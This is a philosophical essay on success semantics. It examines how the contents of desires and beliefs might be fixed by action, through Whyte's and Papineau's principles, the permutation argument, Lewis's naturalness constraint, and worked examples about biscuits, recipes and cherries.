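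The escape initially looks more promising when the aim is to find the content of a desire. In every world where M is true, the trip to the kitchen gets Hanna a biscuit, so the one-belief version gives the right answer if the observer matches her desire with M alone.

But it gives this answer because the content of M already mentions getting a biscuit. Smith's version of the dispositional theory had the same limitation, since it explained wanting tea through beliefs about getting tea. The observer also has to choose the right belief. Hanna may be equally convinced that going to the kitchen will wake the cat. This is also a belief about what her trip will produce, and if the observer matches her desire with it, the result is that she wanted to wake the cat. To avoid this result, the observer has to know that M, not the belief about the cat, combined with her desire to make her go, and anyone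 who knows this already knows that she went for the biscuit.

### Supposing all the operative beliefs true

A simple repair is to suppose that all the operative beliefs are true together. The content of a desire is then among the things the act would bring about in worlds where they are all true. For Hanna this means row 1, so getting a biscuit is again a candidate for the content of her desire.

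In terms of possible worlds, let |B1| be the set of worlds where B1 is true, let |B2| be the set where B2 is true, and let A be the set where Hanna goes to the kitchen to open the tin. The one-belief version uses either |B1| ∩ A or |B2| ∩ A. The repaired version uses |B1| ∩ |B2| ∩ A, and with n operative beliefs it uses

|B1| ∩ |B2| ∩ … ∩ |Bn| ∩ A.

Each further belief either shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged. The smaller the set, the more propositions are true throughout it. The one-belief version failed to attribute the desire for the biscuit because the set it used was too large.

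Row 1 still leaves "being in the kitchen" and "opening the tin" on the list. The observer removes them, as before, by adding belief states in which Hanna would look elsewhere. If she thought the biscuits were in a paper bag in the hall, for example, she would go there, and if she was right she would get a biscuit. So the observer takes the intersection of the beliefs behind each act, and then the union of the resulting sets across acts. The intersection ensures that the wanted outcome is on the list, and the union removes outcomes that came about only because of how she pursued it.

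Shojaeenejad reports that Whyte, in the 1990 article that launched modern success semantics, already read his principle about belief as giving the truth condition of the whole conjunction of beliefs behind an action. González de Prado Salas calls this the standard way to deal with cases where an action based on a true belief fails because of false beliefs held alongside it. The one-belief version is therefore better regarded as an easy misreading of Whyte.

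The repair helps much more with desires than with beliefs. If the observer knows the contents of all the operative beliefs, the rule can do for Hanna what it did for Ivo, subject to the same limits. Now suppose instead that the observer knows that Hanna wants a biscuit and that B2 is the belief that the tin is in the kitchen, and is trying to find the content of B1. Luck aside, her trip succeeds in row 1 only. Whatever B1 is about, it must therefore be true in row 1 and false in row 3, because B2 is true in both rows and she gets a biscuit only in the first. B2 is false in rows 2 and 4, so they don't matter, and B1 could be true or false in either. That leaves four possible contents:

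- The biscuits are in the tin.
- The biscuits are in the tin and the tin is in the kitchen.
- If the tin is in the kitchen, the biscuits are in it.
- The biscuits are in the tin if and only if the tin is in the kitchen.

Each of these, together with B2, guarantees that Hanna gets a biscuit. If the observer doesn't know the content of B2 either, the only constraint is that both beliefs are true in row 1 and not both true in any other row. In each of the other three rows, B1 alone may be true, or B2 alone, or neither. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 pairs of contents that fit the trip equally well. In one of these pairs the contents are swapped, so that B1 is about where the tin is and B2 is about what is in it.

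Papineau points out that when several beliefs lie behind an action, the principle about belief needs an extra clause. A belief's truth condition is then what guarantees success *assuming that the other beliefs are true as well*. As he says, this disqualifies the principle as an analysis of truth conditions, because it uses the notion of truth to explain them. The clause doesn't harm the principle about desire, which explicitly mentions true beliefs and isn't meant to explain truth. But the clause does mean that an observer can't first work out the contents of beliefs one at a time and then use them to find out what the agent wants.

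Whyte's second step goes from sets of beliefs back to single ones. As Shojaeenejad explains it, the observer considers every set of beliefs that a given belief could combine with, and looks for what the success conditions of all those sets have in common. González de Prado Salas quotes a similar proposal by Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel, who take a belief's truth condition to be what stays the same across all the sets it belongs to.

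For example, suppose that on another day Hanna still has B1 but believes that the tin is in the car, so she goes to the car to open it. This trip succeeds only in row 2. Her new belief about the tin is true in rows 2 and 4, so B1 must be true in row 2 and false in row 4. We already know from the first trip that B1 is true in row 1 and false in row 3. Only one of the four contents fits both trips, namely that the biscuits are in the tin.

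This is a real gain, but the observer already had to know what Hanna wanted, where she thought the tin was on each day, and that she acted on the same belief B1 on both days. Her beliefs about where the tin is are no easier to identify than her beliefs about what is in it. Papineau responds by solving for all of them at once, like simultaneous equations. Whyte prefers to begin with a few desires whose contents are already settled, but Chandler argues that beliefs that also serve other desires undermine this plan.

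### Blackburn's objection

The best-known statement of the trouble with single beliefs is by Simon Blackburn, whom Nanay quotes. Blackburn objects to the idea that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees success in acting on it. Even an agent who has got a fact right may have "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head, waiting to misdirect action". He calls this "the familiar holism of the mental". Holism here is the view that no belief has a characteristic effect on behaviour by itself, because what it leads a person to do depends on what else that person believes and wants. (Blackburn adds that there may be obstacles in the world that the agent has never thought of, which is a separate problem.)

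Shojaeenejad illustrates the objection with a man who wants to work on his laptop and goes home to use it, having forgotten that he left it at a friend's house. His belief that he has a laptop is true, but acting on it doesn't satisfy his desire. Shojaeenejad replies that this doesn't count against Whyte, because the man acted on a set of beliefs that included a false one about where the laptop was. If the whole set had been true, he would have found the laptop at home. The repaired version doesn't imply that the truth of one belief in the set is enough for success.

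This reply works well for false beliefs, but "rubbish" could also include bad reasoning. Suppose Hanna is going to the cinema. She correctly believes that the film starts at ten past eight and that the bus takes forty minutes. She subtracts wrongly, concludes that the 7.40 bus will get her there for the start, and arrives at twenty past eight. If the observer supposes only that her beliefs about the film and the bus are true, her act causes her to miss the first ten minutes, and this goes on the list of things she may have wanted. If the observer also supposes that her conclusion about the 7.40 bus is true, there is no possible world in which all three beliefs are true, so everything goes on the list.

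Papineau sees the corresponding problem for his principle about belief and restricts the principle to actions that the agent has *validly* based on the belief. He notes that this seems to bring truth back in, since a valid inference is one that preserves truth. He doubts that using rules of inference that don't mention truth would avoid the circularity, so he appeals to biology instead. In his view, the mechanism that draws inferences has the biological purpose of producing true conclusions from true beliefs, even though it often fails, just as hearts have the purpose of circulating blood even though some stop.

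An observer trying to work out Hanna's desires could apply the same restriction and ignore her trip to the cinema because she reasoned badly, but only if the observer already had some idea of what she was trying to do. Someone who wanted to arrive ten minutes late, perhaps to avoid the advertisements, would have taken the same bus after subtracting correctly.

### Stalnaker's wording

None of the biscuit cases is a counterexample to Stalnaker's own definition of desire. He supposes that all the agent's beliefs are true, so an observer applying his definition goes straight to row 1. His definition of belief likewise supposes that the agent's other beliefs are true. The objection about several beliefs therefore defeats only the one-belief version.

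*Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory* (Pettit 1998) contrasts Stalnaker's approach with one that takes beliefs one at a time. On the one-at-a-time approach, to believe that p is to be disposed to behave in a way that would best serve one's desires if p were true, other things being equal. The phrase "other things being equal" has to cover all the other beliefs that might lead the agent astray. Stalnaker doesn't need the phrase because he starts with the agent's total state of belief. The content of that state is the set of worlds in which the agent's behaviour would best serve its desires. The agent believes that p if and only if p is true in all of those worlds.

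This approach doesn't require us to say what each separate belief contributes to a successful action. If Hanna's total state of belief is a set of worlds that are all in row 1, then she believes that the biscuits are in the tin and that the tin is in the kitchen, because both are true in every world in the set. We also don't have to choose among the 27 ways of dividing row 1 between two beliefs, because there are no longer two separate states to assign contents to.

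However, as Pettit points out, everything that follows from an agent's beliefs is true in all of the agent's belief-worlds, and so are all necessary truths. Taken strictly, this approach therefore implies that a mathematician who proves a theorem has found something that everyone already believed.

Supposing all of an agent's beliefs true, rather than just the operative ones, also brings in more side effects. Suppose Hanna believes that her sister is on the phone in the kitchen, but would go for a biscuit even if she didn't believe this. If the observer uses only her operative beliefs, there will be worlds where her sister is somewhere else, so interrupting a phone call doesn't get on the list. If the observer uses all her beliefs, it does, and the observer then has to remove it by considering what Hanna would do if she thought her sister was out. An observer who follows Whyte avoids this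 extra step but has to find out which beliefs Hanna acted on, whereas an observer who follows Stalnaker has to know everything she believes instead.

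## Assigning contents to all beliefs and desires together

Hanna's belief about the biscuits sends her to the kitchen, keeps her from buying another packet, and leads her to put the tin on a high shelf when her nephew visits. In each case it combines with different beliefs. *The Teleological Theory of Representation* uses this fact to answer the objection that an action depends on several beliefs at once. Papineau proposes to settle the truth conditions of all of an agent's beliefs together, as one solves simultaneous equations.

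Neither x + y = 10 nor x − y = 4 is enough to fix x, but together they imply that x is 7 and y is 3. Truth conditions can be assigned to beliefs in a similar way, with the truth conditions as the unknowns. Each "equation" is the assumption that a belief's truth condition guarantees that the agent gets what it wants, provided the other relevant beliefs are true. A solution gives every belief a truth condition so that all these assumptions hold.

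Nanay restates this proposal and calls it the standard response to Blackburn's objection. Suppose belief B1 produces one action together with B2 and B3, a second with B4 and B5, and a third with B6 and B7. B1 is then about whatever makes all three actions succeed, given that the other beliefs involved are true each time. Those other beliefs get their contents in the same way, from the various actions they help to produce. In Nanay's example, someone believes that the cookies are in the cupboard. The belief's role in several successful actions might determine what it is about, although one successful trip to the cupboard doesn't.

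Solving for all the beliefs together removes the circularity in the clause "assuming that the other beliefs are true as well", because we don't need to know any belief's truth condition in advance. In the same way, we can solve simultaneous equations for x and y without knowing either one first.

We need to know when the same belief is involved twice, without relying on its content to tell. Papineau speaks of belief *types*, which a theorist could in principle identify by their causes and effects. The equations also concern types rather than single occasions. An action can succeed by luck even if a belief behind it is false, for instance because the agent makes a mistake that corrects itself. Papineau therefore looks for the condition that guarantees success whenever beliefs of that type lead to action.

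### Eggs, flour and milk

The following example, invented for this report, is meant to show how much simultaneous equations can settle. Omar sometimes wants pasta, sometimes custard and sometimes white sauce. We assume for now that the observer knows this. As Chandler points out about Whyte's principle, knowing only one of these desires wouldn't be enough to determine a belief's truth condition, because that depends on all the desires the belief can act with.

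Three facts matter: whether there are eggs (p), whether there is flour (q) and whether there is milk (r). Everything else Omar needs is always to hand. He has three beliefs, which the observer knows only by number, and they lead him to act only in pairs:

- Beliefs 1 and 2 lead him to make pasta, which succeeds exactly when there are eggs and flour.
- Beliefs 1 and 3 lead him to make custard, which succeeds exactly when there are eggs and milk.
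- Beliefs 2 and 3 lead him to make white sauce, which succeeds exactly when there are flour and milk.

The obvious solution is that belief 1 is about eggs, belief 2 about flour and belief 3 about milk. The observer can check whether it is the only solution by going through the eight possible worlds. A dish succeeds in a world exactly when both beliefs it is based on are true there.

| Eggs (p) | Flour (q) | Milk (r) | What succeeds | Which beliefs are true |
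|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | all three dishes | 1, 2 and 3 |
| yes | yes | no | pasta | 1 and 2 |
| yes | no | yes | custard | 1 and 3 |
| no | yes | yes | white sauce | 2 and 3 |
| yes | no | no | nothing | at most one |
| no | yes | no | nothing | at most one |
| no | no | yes | nothing | at most one |
| no | no | no | nothing | at most one |

In the four worlds with at least two ingredients, which dishes succeed determines which beliefs are true. In each of the other four, every dish fails, so no two of the beliefs can be true together. Each of these worlds therefore has four options: belief 1 alone is true, belief 2 alone, belief 3 alone, or none of them. The choices are independent, so 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 assignments fit everything Omar does.

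Some of these are only slightly odd. For example, belief 1 could be that there are eggs and something to go with them. Others are very strange. Belief 1 could be that either there are eggs and something to go with them or the kitchen is completely bare. This fits as long as beliefs 2 and 3 are both false when the kitchen is bare.

Adding recipes doesn't always help the observer. Suppose all three beliefs together lead Omar to make pancakes, which need all three ingredients. The observer learns nothing new, because the other dishes already imply that all three beliefs are true when all three ingredients are there. Taking more facts into account makes the problem worse. If the observer also distinguishes worlds where it is raining from worlds where it isn't, there are eight worlds with fewer than two ingredients instead of four, and the number of assignments rises to 65,536. In most of them,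 whether at least one belief about ingredients is true depends partly on the weather.

Now suppose belief 1 can also lead Omar to act without either of the others. When he wants a boiled egg, he puts a pan on, and he succeeds exactly when there are eggs. This fixes the content of belief 1, which is true in the four worlds with eggs and false in the four without. The other two beliefs must then both be false in the world with only eggs, because belief 1 is true there and every action based on two beliefs fails. The number of assignments falls from 256 to 27. If belief 3 also leads him to pour a glass of milk, which succeeds exactly when there is milk, only 4 remain. To get down to one, the observer needs an action that Omar bases on belief 2 alone, such as making paste for his daughter's scrapbook.

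This is because an action tests a belief only in worlds where the other beliefs behind the action are true. On the obvious solution, the beliefs about flour and milk are both false in the world with only eggs, so none of the three dishes depends on whether belief 1 is true there, but boiling an egg does.

But Papineau's point about beliefs that produce actions on their own still applies. When Omar boils an egg, he acts not only on belief 1 but also on his beliefs that he has a pan and that boiling an egg will cook it. The example leaves these beliefs out by assuming that they are true in all eight worlds. Real agents have few beliefs that produce actions without other beliefs whose contents are also unsettled, so many solutions are likely to remain.

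### One equation and two unknowns

So far we have assumed that the observer knows what Omar wants, which is a large assumption in an analysis of desire. If we drop it, the contents of his desires are unknown too, and the simultaneous equations become much less useful.

Papineau's principle about belief explains truth in terms of the satisfaction of desires, and the corresponding principle about desire explains satisfaction in terms of the truth of beliefs. Papineau observes that both express a single principle, that actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires they are aimed at. Using them together is therefore "like trying to solve a single equation with two unknowns". Given x + y = 10, we can work out either unknown from the other, but rewriting the equation as y = 10 − x doesn't give us the value of either.

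Papineau supports this with an argument he credits to Stalnaker's *Inquiry* and to an earlier paper of his own. If true beliefs lead to satisfied desires on any given attribution of beliefs and desires, we can permute what the names and predicates in it refer to, making the same changes in the beliefs and in the desires, and true beliefs will still lead to satisfied desires on the new attribution.

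For example, Ada reaches for the left side of a fruit bowl that holds an apple and a pear. She may want the apple and believe that it is on the left, or she may want the pear and believe that the pear is on the left. Speaks made a similar point about a single disposition. The permutation argument is meant to show that Ada's other dispositions can't decide between the two readings either.

| What Ada is disposed to do | The apple reading | The pear reading |
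|---|---|---|
| In one belief state, she reaches left | She believes the apple is on the left | She believes the pear is on the left |
| In another, she reaches right | She believes the apple is on the right | She believes the pear is on the right |
| In a third, she leaves the bowl alone | She believes there is no apple in it | She believes there is no pear in it |

Each row fits a desire for the apple on the apple reading and a desire for the pear on the pear reading. We can add as many rows as we like, including rows about shopping for fruit and planting fruit trees. As long as we swap apples and pears throughout, the two readings will fit equally well.

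Possible worlds make it clear why. Let |B| be the set of worlds where the beliefs behind an act are true, let A be the set where Ada performs the act, and let |D| be the set where her desire is fulfilled. If true beliefs guarantee success, every world in both |B| and A is also in |D|:

|B| ∩ A ⊆ |D|.

We can pair each world with the one that is just like it except that the apple and the pear swap places and swap whatever happens to them. We then replace every world in |B| and |D| with its partner. The world in which the apple is on the left and Ada reaches left and gets it becomes the world in which the pear is on the left and she reaches left and gets that. She does the same thing in both worlds, so A doesn't change. The new sets are therefore related in the same way as the old ones, and the principle still holds.

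The argument works for any one-to-one pairing of worlds that leaves the agent's acts unchanged. This restriction prevents a pairing from turning the belief that Ada is reaching left into the belief that she is reaching right, but most of what people want concerns the world beyond their own movements.

Ada can see the apple on the left, and on the pear reading she mistakes apples for pears every time she looks at them. This is a good reason to reject the pear reading, but it doesn't come from the principle. The principle implies that Ada will get what she wants if her beliefs are true, but not that they are often true or have anything to do with what is in front of her. Appealing to what she sees relies on the causes of her beliefs as well as on what they lead her to do.

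Some alternative readings are less artificial. *Attitudes and Changing Contexts* (van Rooy 1997) discusses Hilary Putnam's story of a planet, twin earth, where the liquid people call water resembles ours but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. Oscar, who lives on earth, is thirsty and asks for water. We would say he is thinking about H₂O. But van Rooy argues that if content depended only on what people are disposed to do, Oscar might as well be thinking about XYZ.

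He adds that the difficulty doesn't depend on stories about other planets, and quotes a 1986 passage in which Lewis says that "fit is too easy". According to Lewis, one can start with the right attribution, twist the agent's beliefs into something grotesque, and then twist the desires to compensate. The agent's behaviour will fit the twisted attribution exactly as well as the right one. So the problem extends beyond simple exchanges like apples for pears.

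In everyday life, nobody takes these alternatives seriously. Papineau suggests that people exclude most of them by using rough rules about what others are likely to think and want. For instance, people can usually see what is in front of them, and they will be thirsty if they have had nothing to drink for days. But he doubts that such rules are always enough to identify what someone wants. He imagines a woman who keeps feeling a desire that takes her to a certain spot in a park. She isn't sure whether she goes for the flowers or the restful atmosphere, and Papineau thinks that everyday psychology may not provide a way to tell. He believes that there is still a fact of the matter, which depends on the history of her desire as well as her present dispositions.

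### Defining truth and satisfaction as a pair

One could object that there is nothing wrong with defining two things in terms of each other. Philosophers have a standard technique for this, which the literature calls the Ramsey–Carnap–Lewis method after Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, explains the idea with a pair of names, Jack and Jill, that a description introduces together. Suppose someone says that Jack is the man who fell down the hill just before Jill, and Jill is the woman who fell down it just after Jack. Each definition mentions the other person. But we can remove both names and say instead:

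*There are a man x and a woman y such that x fell down the hill and y fell down it just after him.*

If exactly one pair fits this description, x is Jack and y is Jill, and we didn't need to know beforehand who either of them was. Similarly, we can write down a whole theory, replace each term we want to define with a variable, and say that there are things related as the theory describes. The result is called the theory's Ramsey sentence.

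Applied to the principle about true beliefs and satisfied desires, the method gives something like this:

*There are two kinds of state, X and Y, and two properties, T and S, such that X-states and Y-states combine to cause actions, and whenever the X-states behind an action have T, the action gives the Y-state behind it S.*

X-states are meant to be beliefs and Y-states desires, while T is truth and S is satisfaction. None of these four words occurs in the sentence, so it isn't circular.

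Jack and Jill are easy to identify because few pairs of people fall down hills in this way, but many pairs of properties could play the roles of T and S. We can call a belief of Ada's *true\** if it is true on the pear reading, and a desire of hers *satisfied\** if it is satisfied on that reading. Whenever the beliefs behind her actions are true\*, her desires end up satisfied\*. So truth\* and satisfaction\* fit the Ramsey sentence as well as truth and satisfaction do.

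The difference matters even in the simplest case. If the apple is on the left and Ada reaches out and gets it, her belief is true and her desire is satisfied. But her belief is not true\*, since the pear isn't on the left, and her desire is not satisfied\*, since she hasn't got the pear. If all we know about truth and satisfaction is that they fit the Ramsey sentence, we can't say whether she has succeeded or failed.

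The method therefore deals with the circularity but not the lack of information. In the case of Jack and Jill, the description also mentions a hill, which we can find without knowing who they are. The Ramsey sentence for belief and desire mentions actions, but it has nothing like the hill to connect T with the position of the apple, or S with Ada's getting it. Whyte accepts a version of this point about his own two principles. In a passage Chandler quotes, he says they "may not on their own give the contents of desires and beliefs", and he looks for some desires that get their contents in another way.

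### Preferring natural contents

Stalnaker describes the same weakness in a theory that Lewis developed for whole languages. On this theory, the right interpretation of someone's words is the one that comes closest to making everything they accept true. Putnam had argued that such interpretations are far too easy to find, because if any collection of things can be the meaning of a predicate, any consistent theory is true on some interpretation, almost whatever the world is like.

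Lewis's remedy was to restrict what predicates can mean. He held that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others, independently of anyone's theories, and that interpretations should use reasonably natural properties and relations but need not make everything true. As Stalnaker explains, a theory that required a perfect fit would imply that people have either only true beliefs or none. A similar allowance would be useful in Omar's kitchen. Real custard sometimes curdles even when all the ingredients are there, so an observer who insisted on satisfying every equation exactly might find no solution.

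Putnam objected that "natural" is itself a word, so adding a principle about naturalness to the theory only adds one more sentence for a deviant interpretation to make true. Lewis replied that an interpretation has to *conform* to the constraint, which is different from making a statement of the constraint true. Stalnaker finds this reply wholly persuasive. Applied to belief and desire, it means that the constraint limits what the theorist may attribute to Omar, who needn't have any opinion about which properties are natural.

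A preference for natural contents would help a good deal with Omar's 256 assignments. The belief that there are eggs is much more natural than the belief that there are eggs and something to go with them unless the kitchen is bare. But the preference doesn't help with Ada. Apples and pears are about equally natural, so it gives no reason to choose the apple reading over the pear reading.

### Concepts that recur

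So far, the beliefs in the examples have had no parts. But Omar's beliefs that there are eggs in the kitchen and that there is flour in the kitchen seem to have something in common. Papineau takes beliefs to be made up of concepts, each of which makes the same contribution to every belief it occurs in. He then builds each belief's truth condition from these contributions instead of assigning it to the whole belief directly.

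Papineau introduces concepts partly to solve a problem about beliefs whose truth never varies. The belief that snow is white isn't about grass, yet actions based on it will succeed if and only if grass is green, because snow is white and grass is green. To solve this, he considers what the concept of snow contributes to other beliefs, such as the belief that there is snow on the road, and what the concept of being white contributes to others. Putting these contributions together gives a belief about snow.

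Papineau also uses concepts to extend the method to beliefs that could hardly help anyone succeed. Two philosophers gave him examples: the belief that there are no agents, and the belief that all one's actions are doomed to failure. The truth of either belief could not make an action succeed. But the concepts of an agent and of failure also occur in more useful beliefs. Papineau hopes to work out what the concepts contribute to those beliefs, and then use these contributions to give the useless beliefs their truth conditions.

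In Omar's case, recurring concepts can reduce the 256 assignments to one. Suppose the observer knows that each of his three beliefs is that a certain ingredient is in the kitchen, and that the ingredient is eggs, flour or milk. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to match beliefs with ingredients. From the pasta, the observer can infer that beliefs 1 and 2 are about eggs and flour, in some order, and from the custard, that beliefs 1 and 3 are about eggs and milk, again in some order. So belief 1 is about eggs, belief 2 about flour and belief 3 about milk. The strange contents are ruled out because no single ingredient corresponds to them.

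A recurring concept of negation would help in a different way. Suppose Omar sometimes believes the opposite of belief 2, and that this belief and belief 1 together lead him to cook eggs for a friend whom any flour would make ill. He succeeds exactly when there are eggs and no flour. Whatever belief 2 is about, either it or its opposite is true in every world, so in every world some action tests belief 1. Making pasta succeeds when there are eggs and flour, and cooking for the friend succeeds when there are eggs but no flour, so belief 1 is true in both cases. If there are no eggs, both actions fail, so belief 1 is false. The observer has found the content of belief 1 without a case in which Omar acts on it alone.

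These results depend on what the observer already knows. In one case the observer knew the meaning of "is in the kitchen" and the list of ingredients, and in the other the observer knew that one belief was the opposite of another. In both cases the observer also knew what Omar wanted.

Without that last piece of knowledge, concepts don't remove the difficulty about Ada. If the same concept occurs in her desire and in her belief about the left side of the bowl, both must be about apples or both about pears. This excludes a mixed reading on which she wants the apple and believes that the pear is on the left, but that reading already conflicted with the principle that true beliefs lead to success. We could still swap apples and pears throughout her beliefs and desires. Papineau states the permutation argument in terms of names and predicates, so it applies directly to the parts from which he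 builds contents. *The Price of Inscrutability* discusses similar arguments about language, which conclude that there is no fact of the matter whether "London" refers to the English city or to Sydney. The paper argues that accepting this conclusion has unacceptable theoretical consequences.

Considering concepts and naturalness together may rule out more interpretations than considering them separately. Suppose Ada believes that the apple in the bowl is red and the pear green, and reaches left when she wants something red. On the pear reading, what looked like her concept of red has to apply to the green pear. But she also uses this concept at traffic lights. We could say that it applies to green things everywhere, and reinterpret all her beliefs and desires about traffic lights to match. Or we could say that it applies to green fruit and red lights, which is the sort of unnatural grouping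 that Lewis wanted to exclude. The more connections Ada's concepts have with each other, the harder it is to carry out the swap without such groupings. Whether any complete swap would be acceptable for a real person is hard to say, and depends on how much weight naturalness should have against other considerations.

Not everyone who explains desire by dispositions to act can use concepts in this way. According to Stanley, Stalnaker wanted an account of representation that is consistent with there being no language of thought, or system of sentence-like representations in the mind. Stalnaker thinks two agents can have the same beliefs even if they represent them in radically different forms. He also doubts that Lewis's restriction to natural properties can be carried over from language to thought without assuming that thoughts have a linguistic structure, which Lewis himself wanted to avoid.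 An observer who uses Ada's concepts to narrow down her desires therefore needs some reason to think that her beliefs have parts and divide in the way the observer supposes, since her dispositions to reach left or right might be the same if they didn't.

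## Finding a starting point that does not presuppose content

Ada's dispositions fit the apple reading and the pear reading equally well. To choose between them, an observer needs some other source of information about her beliefs or desires. If the observer could settle a few contents independently, the principle that true beliefs lead to satisfied desires might be enough to settle the rest. Whyte and Papineau start with desires, though they rely on different facts about them, while Stalnaker starts with beliefs.

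### What makes a desire go away

Someone who wants chocolate usually stops wanting it once she has eaten some. Bertrand Russell suggested in 1921 that the object of a desire is whatever makes the desire go away. This account has the advantage of not mentioning beliefs, but things other than a desire's object can also make it go away. As Chandler points out, a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end an ambition.

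Whyte's remedy is to consider what the person will do next time. Someone who finds chocolate in the fridge becomes more likely to go there when she next wants chocolate, but sour milk doesn't encourage anyone to drink more of it when they are next hungry. Whyte calls the desires that he hopes to explain in this way *basic desires*. He gave no formal statement of the theory, but Chandler reconstructs it roughly as follows. A basic desire D is for an outcome G if and only if:

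- D causes some action A, A causes G, and G makes D go away; and
- D's going away makes D more likely to cause A in future.

Shojaeenejad emphasises that Whyte's theory depends on what *would* happen, whereas Fred Dretske's similar theory relied on what the agent had actually learned from past rewards. On Whyte's version, a woman who has never eaten a cherry can have a basic desire for cherries, provided cherries would end the desire and reinforce whatever she had done to get them.

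Some desires seem to survive their own fulfilment. *The Teleological Theory of Representation* gives the example of salted peanuts, which make people want more salted peanuts. Whyte considers someone who drinks the cup of tea she wanted and then wants another. He replies that her original desire has gone and she now has a new one, for a second cup. This is plausible, but it requires an observer to tell one long desire from two short ones. The obvious way is by what the desires are for, which is what the observer is trying to find out. The observer would need another way to count desires, perhaps by the brain states that realise them.

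Whyte takes two cases about cherries more seriously. In the first, Prema wants to eat genuine cherries because she thinks they are healthier than imitation ones, but she can't taste the difference. She buys imitation cherries by mistake and eats them. Her desire goes away, and she becomes more likely to return to the same stall. The theory therefore implies that imitation cherries were among the things she wanted. In the second, Prema wants to have some cherries, and someone slips a few into her handbag while she isn't looking. She doesn't know she has what she wanted, so her desire persists and she becomes no more likely to repeat anything she did.

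In both cases, Prema fails to notice something. Whyte therefore restricts the theory to normal conditions. He can't define these as the conditions in which a desire goes away if and only if the agent has got what she wanted, since that would be circular. He also can't define them as the usual conditions, because mistakes might be usual, for example if most of the cherries in Prema's town were imitations. He proposes that conditions are normal if the outcome would still end the desire and reinforce the behaviour however much the agent's perception improved. If Prema had a better palate, she would notice that the cherries were imitations and would still want real ones. She would also notice the cherries going into her bag if she had sharper eyes.

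The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objects that this is also circular. In a passage Shojaeenejad quotes, she says that to decide what counts as an improvement in perception, "assumptions have to be made about what I want". Shojaeenejad thinks that defining improvement as the ability to tell more things apart, whatever the person wants, makes the circularity less obvious but doesn't remove it. Being able to tell one microscopic event from another would have no bearing on whether Prema wants cherries. The relevant improvement is the ability to tell real cherries from imitations, and an observer can pick it out only by assuming that the difference matters to her.

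Better perception might also change what Prema wants. She is now happy with any cherries, but with a much finer palate she might want only those with a particular acidity. If ordinary cherries then failed to end her desire, this wouldn't show that she had never wanted them. To rule out such changes, the observer would again have to know what she originally wanted.

Shojaeenejad adds a case that better perception can't help with. Suppose someone paralyses Prema, puts a cherry in her mouth and works her jaws. She eats a cherry, as she wanted, but she hasn't done anything, so there is no behaviour to reinforce.

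### Chandler's dilemma

Even if Whyte can deal with these problems, most desires are not basic. Chandler mentions the desire to be cremated and the desire that one's distant descendants should prosper. People with these desires will not be alive to lose them when they are fulfilled, or to repeat the behaviour that led to their fulfilment.

Whyte plans to identify the contents of these desires through beliefs. The observer first finds out what the basic desires are for. The observer then uses Whyte's principle about belief to work out the contents of the beliefs that act with them, and uses those beliefs and his principle about desire to work out the contents of further desires, "and so on".

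Chandler argues that the plan can't identify what any desires beyond the basic ones are for. Suppose Prema has a basic desire to eat cherries, and also wants her great-grandchildren to have cherry trees after her death. She believes the tree by her wall is a cherry tree. Because of this belief, she picks fruit from the tree when she wants cherries, and plants cuttings from its lower branches in a field when she thinks about her great-grandchildren. The observer knows that the basic desire is for cherries, and hopes to use the belief about the tree to discover what she wants for her great-grandchildren.

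Whyte's principle about belief covers *any* desire that a belief would combine with to cause action. So to find the truth condition of the belief about the tree, the observer must already know what Prema's planting is for, which is what the observer hoped to learn from the belief.

If the belief instead combined only with her desire to eat cherries, the observer could work out what the belief was about, but it would play no part in the planting and so couldn't show what the planting was for. The same problem arises for every other belief Prema has. If it combines with her desire about her great-grandchildren, the observer can't yet say what it is about, and if it doesn't, it can't help explain the planting.

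A natural response is to weaken the principle. The observer could begin by asking what would fulfil *this* desire, the basic one, rather than any desire that combines with the belief to cause action. Chandler's note doesn't discuss this response, and the following assessment is not from the literature.

Let S₁ be the set of worlds in which picking fruit from the tree gets Prema cherries, and let S₂ be the set in which planting the cuttings gives her great-grandchildren cherry trees. For simplicity, suppose that her other beliefs are true, including her belief that each cutting will grow into the same kind of tree as the branch it came from. Whyte's own principle then gives her belief about the tree the content S₁ ∩ S₂. The weakened principle gives it the content S₁, which the observer can identify without knowing anything about her great-grandchildren, so the observer can at least get started.

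But S₁ is too large. It includes worlds in which the tree is a plum tree with a single cherry branch grafted onto it. In those worlds, Prema gets cherries when she picks fruit from that branch, but the cuttings from the lower branches grow into plum trees. So the observer can conclude only that, in every world where her belief is true, the planting would give her great-grandchildren fruit trees of some kind, not cherry trees in particular.

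The observer cannot correct this by treating S₁ as a first guess and revising it after finding a content for Prema's desire about her great-grandchildren. The observer chose that content because it comes about throughout S₁. In every world in S₁, Prema already has cherries to eat and her great-grandchildren have fruit trees, so there is nothing to revise. The observer is left with a wrong answer that satisfies both of Whyte's principles in their original form.

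| | What Prema believes about the tree | What she wants for her great-grandchildren |
|---|---|---|
| The intended answer | It is a cherry tree, lower branches included | Cherry trees |
| The answer the observer reaches | It has cherries she can pick | Fruit trees of some kind |

Giving up Whyte's step-by-step order and solving for everything at once doesn't help either, since both rows are solutions. Knowing that Prema wants to eat cherries rules out some other solutions, such as one in which she wants to eat plums, but both rows are consistent with that desire.

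The weakened principle gives the right result only if S₁ is contained in S₂, that is, if everything the planting depends on is already needed for getting cherries to eat. Using several basic desires makes this more likely. For example, if Prema also likes to pick fruit from the lower branches, that excludes the worlds with a single grafted branch. But the observer can't use basic desires to test for differences that arise only after her death. If all cherry trees started producing plums on the day she dies, her basic desires would all turn out as well as in a normal world, so even together they don't show that her beliefs exclude such a world. To exclude it, the observer would have to prefer natural contents, as Lewis did. That preference is reasonable, but the observer can't discover it by seeing which desires go away.

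### Starting from experiences

Shojaeenejad thinks Whyte started from the wrong desires. A desire for cherries goes away when the agent *believes* she has had cherries, and she can be wrong about that. Shojaeenejad proposes to start from what he calls immediate desires. The clearest examples are desires for one's own experiences, such as the taste of cherries. Real and imitation cherries both give Prema this taste, so it doesn't matter that she can't tell them apart. If the taste ends her desire and reinforces what she did, then that desire was for the taste.

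This doesn't depend on her having any views about her desires. A baby can want a sweet taste without thinking about wanting it. An adult may sincerely say that she wants only real cherries and still have a craving that any cherry-like taste would end. Shojaeenejad suggests that someone may become more likely to repeat an action that produces the taste, even if she would have bet that it wouldn't.

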